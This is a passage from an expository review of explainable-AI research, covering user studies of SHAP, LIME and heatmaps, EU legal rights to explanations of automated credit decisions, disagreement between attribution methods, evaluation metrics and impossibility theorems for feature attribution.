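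Amoukou and Brunel prefer a global measure called Shapley effects, which applies Shapley's rule to the share of the output's variance that each group of features explains. These scores are never negative and add up to 100%, so effects in opposite directions cannot cancel. When features are correlated, however, an unused feature still gets credit. For f = x₁, the Shapley effects are 59.5% for x₁ and 40.5% for x₂.

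## Whether explanations help the people who receive them, from 2020

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be useless if its reader misunderstands it or treats it as a reason to stop looking for faults. The wolf-and-husky test of LIME used 27 people and an obvious fault. Later experiments used more people and less obvious faults.

### Data scientists and their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Five used SHAP charts, and the other six used the curves of an additive model, which people can read directly.

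The researchers had planted four faults in the data. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. This caused a spike in the predictions at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about it. Three noticed that education appeared twice, three questioned the arbitrary ranges for working hours, and one spotted that federal employees appeared under three different names. Together, the participants made a quarter of the possible detections, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

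Yet the participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across the survey, about two thirds of the ratings were favourable. Fewer than 6% of participants could accurately explain what the scores in any one type of chart meant. Participants with the additive model read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP.

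No group worked without charts, so the low detection rate might be no worse than data scientists would manage unaided. The result for the rearranged charts is more worrying, because people were still willing to use the model even though those charts were nonsense.

Participants with more machine learning experience rated readiness lower. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe a similar pattern among 23 data scientists. Novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and cared more about efficiency.

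### Faults that nobody suspects

Explanations would be especially valuable if they exposed faults that nobody was looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they do by training image networks to rely on a false cue: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to hand X-rays of children in one age group. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images changed its prediction to the category paired with that cue more than 85% of the time.

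They compared four kinds of gradient heatmap with a map that marked only the cue. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. The faulty networks' heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for hand X-rays with a tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. Sound networks' heatmaps also tended to mark the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that a network relies on it.

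Someone who knows nothing about the tag may never examine an image that has one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared faulty and sound networks on images without the cue, and concluded that the heatmaps gave no sign of the fault. Their numbers don't clearly support this, because the two networks' maps did differ on hand X-rays, with a similarity below 0.4 for three of the four methods. But a user normally has no sound network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some post-hoc explanations may help to detect unknown false cues.

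Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. Only one of two groups received a warning about possible false cues. Some people saw heatmaps, and others saw one of two kinds of explanation outside the four families: scores for concepts that a user specifies with example images, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

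| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps helped modestly. Without them, people gave both models a 4. With them, the faulty model's rating fell to 3, while the sound model's stayed at 4. A 3 is the middle of the scale and suggests doubt more than rejection, and none of the groups without a warning clearly rejected the faulty model.

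### Clinicians and biased advice

Clinicians often see an explanation together with a recommendation, so it matters whether the explanation helps them reject bad advice. In a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 US hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how AI advice changed this figure, in percentage points.

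| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would not have offset the harm from the biased advice.

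The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A heatmap can therefore show a model's fault without leading its reader to reject the model's advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its 51 studies at low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The additional gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

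In another of the eight, 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactuals above LIME and a heatmap method for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But such ratings are weak evidence of better decisions, because people can think they understand an explanation when they don't, as the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues did with their charts.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the AI's advice was correct in every case. Anything that made clinicians follow the AI more often would therefore have improved their accuracy, so the result can't show whether the explanations improved their judgement or only made them more willing to agree. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing incorrect advice too.

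### Written explanations and confidence figures

Language models can now justify an answer in fluent prose. These written explanations are not one of the four families, but *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared them with heatmaps and a display of the model's confidence.

In the first study, 27 students solved visual pattern puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing a heatmap or written explanation. The explanations did not make them more accurate but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Seeing the AI's answer alone had not raised it.

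The second study had 100 students in five groups of 20. Each student tried ten difficult puzzles. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other groups saw the answers of an AI that was wrong on four of the ten puzzles:

| What students saw | Overall accuracy | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and written explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
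| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |

Students who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5% right, and those who also saw a heatmap got 55.0%. The AI alone got 60%.

The evidence for the large gap between 16.2% and 37.5% is weaker than it first appeared. Each group faced 80 wrong answers, so the percentages represent about 13 and 30 corrections. The first version of the paper reported a significant difference in corrections across conditions (p < .001), but it gave the same test statistic, 50.55, for corrections and for overall accuracy, which suggests a mistake. The revised version has the same percentages but reports that the differences across conditions narrowly missed significance (p = .055). This result doesn't establish that written explanations make errors harder to notice, but with only 20 people in each group, it doesn't show that the two displays are equally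 good either.

A third study had the opposite result. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools, with help from an AI that was again right 60% of the time. Students with written explanations from a language model got 72.5% right, which was better than the AI alone. Those who saw only the answer got 48.5%, those with explanations by human experts got 55.5%, and those with probabilities got 47.0%. The language model's explanations also led to the most corrections, 47.5%. (Here too, the paper gives identical statistics for accuracy and corrections.)

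Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit verbal questions better than visual puzzles. The probabilities were also less informative in the LSAT study, because the model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. The studies used different models, explanations and tasks, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

### The legal right to an explanation in the EU

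All of these experiments concern people who use a model, but the people it makes decisions about may have a legal right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low.

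The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes a credit agency that gave a woman a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. When she tried to enforce that decision, a second court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also list scores from the same calculation over the surrounding year, so that the woman could check its account.

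The Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises what a company must do:

- It must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It cannot simply hand over an algorithm, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
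- If it believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access to trade secrets in general.

This standard does not name any explanation method, but some fit it better than others. Surrogates and conditional SHAP scores can both point to data that the model ignores, so neither reliably shows which data the company used. Counterfactuals and individual curves are closer to the Court's suggestion about different data because they come from running the model itself.

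Two newer laws add to these rights. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. People can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give them this right.

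The revised Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance for the consumer to express their view, and a review of the decision.

As of December 2026, the GDPR right applies, and member states have had to apply the credit directive's rules since 20 November. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on the definition of such systems, so it is a less certain basis for a claim than the GDPR or the credit directive.

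### What a person needs to contest a decision

The GDPR also gives people a right to contest many automated decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They consider three kinds of local explanation, each of which may conflict with a common-sense expectation:

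| Explanation | Expectation | Example of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | The bank would approve a nearly identical applicant |
| LIME | A feature should affect the prediction in a certain direction | Asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely |
| Anchor | Certain facts should be enough for approval | The model rejects nearly everyone who meets a rule, including people with those facts |

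Expectations can be wrong. For example, a bank has a good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult. But Freiesleben and colleagues show that even when an expectation is correct, a violation proves only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the case. If two nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision and get different ones, one of the decisions is wrong. It could be the approval, in which case the rejected applicant has no grounds for a reversal.

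LIME gives even weaker evidence. If its formula fits the model closely enough, a slope in the wrong direction shows that some nearby predicted probability is inaccurate, but the error may be too small to change any decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is an error in the person's data, such as an outdated employment status or a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. To show that the error matters, the person needs to see the data and run the model with the correct values.

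A counterfactual can sometimes serve the same purpose. Suppose the missed payment that led Jane's model to reject an applicant was a recording error. A counterfactual that removes the missed payment would then show that correcting the record would reverse the decision. The applicant would still have to prove the error, and a counterfactual that changed a different feature would not help.

People can also provide relevant evidence that the model did not consider. For example, if a model flags a student for cheating, the student might submit earlier drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions are the best possible for the available features. Real models do not meet this condition, and people are likely to submit only evidence that helps them. Someone therefore still has to judge how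 much weight to give the new evidence.

Their third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a bank could have trained many models by the same process, and 30% would approve an applicant while 70% would reject her. A model picked at random then has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, whichever decision is correct.

This is useful evidence that the decision was partly arbitrary, but the 30% is not the probability that her rejection was wrong. The formula uses the smaller share, so it would also give 30% if 70% of the models would approve her and the bank happened to use one that rejected her. Her case would then be much stronger. An explanation should therefore report how many models agree with the actual decision as well as the lower bound.

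Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all of this evidence. The ruling in C-203/22 supports them most clearly on access to personal data and to information about how different data would change the result. It offers less support for a right to know what other models would have decided, because it concerns the procedure the company actually applied.

They accept that training extra models and reviewing new evidence could be expensive, and that letting people query a model could expose company secrets. But they question whether a company should automate a decision at all if it can't give people what they need to contest it.

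## Comparing methods on the same model, from 2022

A bank that has to explain why it rejected a loan application can run LIME, SHAP or a gradient method, and each may list different features as important. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists about such conflicts, and 84% said they regularly encountered them. The journal version with experiments and a follow-up study appeared in 2024.

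### How often methods disagree

The researchers turned the interviewees' descriptions into six measures. Suppose that one method ranks an applicant's top three features as income (+), missed payments (−) and age (+), where the sign shows whether a feature raised or lowered the model's output, and that another ranks them as income (−), age (+) and missed payments (−).

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
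|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that are in both lists | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |
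| Rank correlation | 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones | 0.5 |

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network that predicts COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it is a lenient measure here because the researchers compared the top five of the seven features. Two random sets of five would share 71% of their members on average.

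Disagreement was worse for a network that sorts news articles by topic. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photos, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches while the gradient methods scored single pixels, so the size of the units may matter a great deal. But the methods also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

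On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs agreed much less. This makes sense because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two also account for the feature's value. In the toy model, f = x₁ × x₂, the slopes at (2, 1) are 1 and 2, but multiplying each by its feature's value gives 2 and 2.

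Counterfactual methods also disagree with each other. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared about 92,000 counterfactuals and found the disagreement "alarmingly high". This is a different kind of problem because several counterfactuals can be correct at once, and a company could pick the one that leaves out an embarrassing feature.

### How practitioners settle conflicts

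In the follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 data scientists and researchers five pairs of strongly conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network. Participants who noticed a conflict could choose one method or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7% of the conflicts that involved that method.

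About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were based on intuition about which features ought to matter. The suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data accounted for another 23%. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky because, if the model is faulty, a correct explanation of it should look wrong.

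Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half used personal rules of thumb, five described no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

### Why a conflict does not identify the wrong method

At (2, 1) in the toy model, the plain gradient gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 2, while conditional SHAP gives them 1.9 and −0.8. The rankings are reversed, and the scores for x₂ have opposite signs. Both calculations are correct, and the scores differ because the two methods measure different things.

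Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend some checks before reporting that two methods really disagree. Both methods should explain the same output in the same units, such as pixels or patches, use the same baseline, and treat absent features the same way. The user should also compare each result with one from a much larger sample to see how much of the difference is sampling error.

By this standard, many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues counted are not real disagreements, because the methods calculate different quantities. That is correct, but someone who reads both charts as lists of the most important features still has to decide which quantity answers their question.

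*GRANITE* (2026) traces such conflicts to how methods handle interactions and correlated features. It divides the data into regions where these matter less, and in its synthetic example the methods then agree. This helps find the source of a conflict, but agreement doesn't prove the methods are right.

*XALIGN* (2026) suggests that agreement between methods is "a practical indicator of explanation robustness", because a result that several methods share is less likely to come from the quirks of one. But the methods it compares, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, are not very independent, because the first two both estimate Shapley values and KernelSHAP is a form of LIME.

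Methods from different families can mislead in the same way. For the toy model, the best linear surrogate and the partial dependence plots both suggest that neither feature matters. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals in training a model.

### A model whose importances are known

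A better test uses a model for which researchers already know the correct explanation. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a US health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. One of their models was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features. Researchers can read the importance of each term directly from this model.

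In a 2022 comparison, researchers ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the same model and compared the resulting feature rankings with the true ranking. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
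| LIME, any number of samples | about 0.63 | 81% |

KernelSHAP's errors were therefore partly sampling noise, which more computing reduces, but LIME's were not, since more samples did not help. The overlap between LIME's ten highest-ranked features and the true top ten was 0.45, measured as shared features divided by all features in either list. That means about six of LIME's ten were right, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe the result as getting roughly half wrong.

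This is good evidence that LIME, as they ran it, gives a poor global ranking for this model, but weaker evidence about LIME in general. They encoded categories as whole numbers, which may have hurt LIME because it fits straight lines. The true ranking is also open to some dispute, because there is more than one reasonable way to divide a two-feature term between the features.

TreeSHAP reached 0.884, but on a different model made of boosted trees, so its score can't be compared directly with the others. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two models.

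### Rebuilding the model's predictions

Most models don't come with known importances. Selbæk and Hammer instead measure how well someone could reproduce a model's outputs from the explanation alone:

1. Turn the explanation into one curve per feature. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) already provide curves. For SHAP, sort the cases into 20 groups by the feature's value and average its scores in each group. For LIME, first multiply each slope by the distance between the case's value and the feature's average, then do the same.
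2. For a new case, read the height of each curve at that case's value, and add the heights and a constant.
3. Compare the totals with the model's outputs on cases kept out of training, using R-squared.

Only the constant is fitted, so a high score has to come from the curves. They used 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets and four types of model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. These are the average scores on the real data:

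| Method | Original curves | Values shuffled within each curve | Each curve rescaled to fit the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling the curves made every score much worse, so the test depends on what an explanation contains. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. ALE and partial dependence scored too closely to rank, even though ALE was designed for correlated features.

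In the last column, where each curve has its own multiplier, SHAP's lead over partial dependence shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018, and LIME gains 0.22. LIME's curves were therefore much better in shape than in size. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to LIME's fitting procedure, which shrinks the slopes towards zero.

SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on all five synthetic datasets with **independent features**, by 0.005 on average. In theory, no sum of single-feature curves can beat partial dependence when features are independent. SHAP's lead on real data must therefore come from dependence between features.

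The toy model shows how this can happen. Its flat partial dependence curves score 0. But averaging the marginal SHAP scores of x₁ over real cases with the same x₁ gives 0.45x₁² − 0.45. This is exactly the ALE curve, so SHAP and ALE both score 0.98.

That result depends on the averaging, a step that Selbæk and Hammer added to SHAP. To check its influence, they averaged the model's own outputs in the same way, without using any explanation method. After rescaling, the averaged outputs scored 0.781 on the real data, compared with 0.823 for SHAP. The SHAP scores do add information, but averaging alone achieves most of the same performance.

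**The correlation sweep** measured how much rescaling improved the partial dependence curves as features became more correlated. In theory, rescaling should not help when features are independent.

| Correlation | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1% to 0.3% | −4.1% to −1.5% | −0.3% to 0.3% | −0.4% to 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
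| 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 18% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 59% | 38% |

The gap between model types probably exists because trees cannot output values far outside the range they learned, while the other two can extrapolate wildly at points far from the data. Selbæk and Hammer did not test this explanation. They conclude that leaving the curves unscaled worsens results by only 1% to 2% at correlations typical of real data. The effect appears larger on their own real datasets, where rescaling raised the average for partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%.

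Selbæk and Hammer excluded one dataset, magic_telescope, that would have made partial dependence look worse. Its partial dependence curves for the support vector machine did so badly that this single result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that they removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. They could have kept it by reporting medians as well.

The study covers only tabular data, so it provides no ranking of heatmaps or explanations of text. Selbæk and Hammer mostly used LIME's default settings and tried only one number of groups for the averaging step, so tuning might change the scores. The test also scores each explanation with a sum instead of having a person read it, so an explanation with forty accurate curves could score very well and still be useless to a loan officer.

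### Does this support black boxes?

Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use readable models. They measured each predictor by the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917, an additive model fitted directly to the data scored 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895. A user could therefore have the black box's accuracy and an explanation nearly as informative as the additive model.

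This argument is weaker than it looks because the black box's extra accuracy comes mainly from interactions, which single-feature curves leave out. The explanation therefore omits the part of the model that justified choosing the black box. Someone who will only look at single-feature curves could use the additive model, whose curves are exact.

In the cardiovascular study, the readable model performed almost as well as the best of the nine alternatives. After Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two features that people usually acquire only after a diagnosis, the readable model scored 0.843 on the same measure and the best alternative scored 0.844.

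### Metrics that prefer a damaged explanation

Researchers have proposed many other ways to score explanations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but found no agreed standard. The metrics are hard to check because the true explanation is usually unknown. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that metrics also conflict with one another on tabular data.

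Selbæk and Hammer tested the metrics by deliberately damaging explanations and counting how often each metric rated the original better. Guessing would score 50%. In the table, the noise is half as large as each curve's own variation.

| Metric | What it rewards | Noise added | Values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Scores that match the effect of setting groups of features to their averages | 94% | 99.8% |
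| Rebuilt predictions | Curves that reproduce the model's outputs | 93% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that change little when the input changes slightly | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Scores that predict the effect of small random changes | 76% | 35% |
| Sparseness | Scores concentrated on a few features | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | The same, with a different formula | 34% | 28% |

Sparseness and complexity usually rated the damaged version better because noise tends to inflate some features' scores at random, which makes the scores more concentrated. Neither metric was meant to measure accuracy, so this is mainly a warning against treating a better rating as a sign of a better explanation. Infidelity's failure is more serious because it is supposed to detect explanations that don't match the model.

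Max-sensitivity's success should also be treated with some caution. The metric detects instability, which noise causes by making curves jagged, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Selbæk and Hammer concede that damaging curves may favour metrics like their own, and that their metric did no better than faithfulness correlation.

### How binning a feature changes its score

Data preparation can also change the scores. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census data to predict high incomes, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band without changing the model. With three bands of equal width, the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41.

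Patel explained the predictions for 120 people before and after this change. The change used three, five or ten bands, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel also reran KernelSHAP and LIME on the unchanged data to see how much their scores varied by chance.

KernelSHAP's score for age typically changed by 2.4 to 59 times its chance variation, depending on the bands. LIME's change exceeded its chance variation in only two of the six versions, both with three bands. With both methods, the three most important features usually stayed the same, so someone who only wanted a shortlist would hardly have noticed the changes.

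The model's yes-or-no predictions hardly changed either. With three equal-width bands, they changed for 5.8% of people, but 94% had an unusually large change in their SHAP score for age while their prediction stayed the same. Checking that a model still predicts well after the data changes therefore doesn't show that its explanations are the same.

LIME is not necessarily more reliable, because its scores varied by chance about five times as much as KernelSHAP's, relative to their total size, and this could hide a real effect. KernelSHAP's changes may also be correct. Patel proves that in this experiment, KernelSHAP in effect explains the original model for a person of the rounded age, compared with other people whose ages are also rounded. If the model treats a 20-year-old as 29, the explanation should reflect that.

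The study covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model, and it measures how much explanations change, not whether they are right. Its check for chance variation is still worth copying, because it only requires rerunning the method with a different random seed. A bank that compares two LIME explanations should also confirm that both use the same settings, including whether LIME's own binning is switched on.

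## Theorems on what explanations can show, from 2022

Experiments like these cover particular models and datasets. Since 2022, researchers have also proved theorems about whole classes of models. The theorems help explain why methods disagree, and they identify conclusions that nobody can safely draw from an explanation alone.

### One recipe behind eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods follow the same recipe. Each one changes the case at random, compares the model f with a linear formula g on the changed inputs, and reports the weights of the formula that fits best:

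g* = the formula g that minimises the average of loss(f, g) over the neighbourhood.

The methods differ only in how they change the case (the neighbourhood) and in what the formula has to match (the loss).

| Method | How it changes the case | What the formula has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Adds a vanishingly small amount of noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds more noise | Slopes |
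| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Adds the same noise as SmoothGrad | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies all features by one random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies all features by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Sets random features to zero and gives similar inputs more weight | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero and uses Shapley's weights | Outputs |
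| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to zero | Changes in output |

Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop do not fit the recipe.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst error, over all possible inputs, that any formula of the chosen type can have. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least d. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong. Its error there is at least d by definition. The other neighbourhood is the set of points on a straight line from the case to that input.

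Suppose both features in the toy model, f = x₁ × x₂, stay between −2 and 2. The best linear formula always returns 0 and is wrong by 4 at the corners, so d is 4. The gradient at (2, 1) gives the formula x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, which is wrong by at most 0.01 if neither feature moves more than 0.1 from that point. At (−2, −2), the model returns 4 and this formula returns −8, an error of 12.

The theorem is correct but limited. Its proof allows the other neighbourhood to extend to (−2, −2), where nobody would expect a slope measured at (2, 1) to hold. One method could still beat another in every neighbourhood that a user cares about. If the model is linear, d is 0 and the theorem doesn't rule anything out.

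Han and colleagues test the methods on linear models. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 5), the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, 3 and 1. The other five methods multiply each weight by the feature's value and return 3 and 5. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first group for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for yes-or-no features. The recommendation for continuous features makes sense for someone who wants slopes, but dividing the output of 8 between the features requires the 3 and 5.

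A better argument for their advice is that methods that only switch features to zero can miss how the model behaves between zero and a feature's actual value. The model sin(πx) returns 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so these methods give x no weight, although the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1.

They also explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy and disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest. When they replaced these features with zeros, the methods that return 3 and 5 in the example did best at finding unimportant features. When they added noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Methods therefore score better when the metric disturbs the input in the same way they do.

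### Two models with the same score

Suppose a loan model uses only an applicant's savings, in thousands of pounds, and every amount from 0 to 10 is equally common. An applicant has 8. Consider two possible models:

- Model A returns the savings divided by 10.
- Model B returns 0 up to 2.4, climbs in a straight line to 1 at 6, and then falls in a straight line to 0.6 at 10.

Both models return 0.8 for this applicant and 0.5 on average, so SHAP gives savings a score of 0.3 in both. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives savings 0.8 in both. But saving a little more would raise model A's output and lower model B's.

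Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, prove that such pairs exist for every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness**: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity**: if the model adds up a separate curve for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own curve.

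Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal averaging have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional averaging but do not prove it.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet the second condition.

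Now suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let p be the user's chance of being right about the least favourable rising model, and q the chance of being right about the least favourable falling model. Then

p + q ≤ 1.

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours.

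The proof works like the savings example. Linearity means only the feature's own curve matters, and completeness makes the attribution equal to the curve's height minus its average. Bending the curve outside the range changes its average, so it can produce any attribution without affecting the behaviour inside the range.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to three questions:

- **Recourse**: would raising or lowering the feature increase the output?
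- **Spurious features**: does the output react to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?
- **Local sensitivity**: does a very small change in the feature affect the output? The plain gradient always answers this correctly if the change is small enough, but complete and linear methods can still fail.

On these grounds, Bilodeau and colleagues criticise an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), who interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

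### Evidence from simple and trained models

A worst-case limit doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study the average over a family of very simple models, a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for the slope in 25% to 50% of these models.

The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline averages 0. If n is 2 and the baseline is the single value 0.8, all the stated conditions hold, but the sign is wrong for only about 2% of models.

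They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved each tested feature's value by up to 10% of its range in both directions to see how the output really changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests, both for recourse and for spurious features. On some tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

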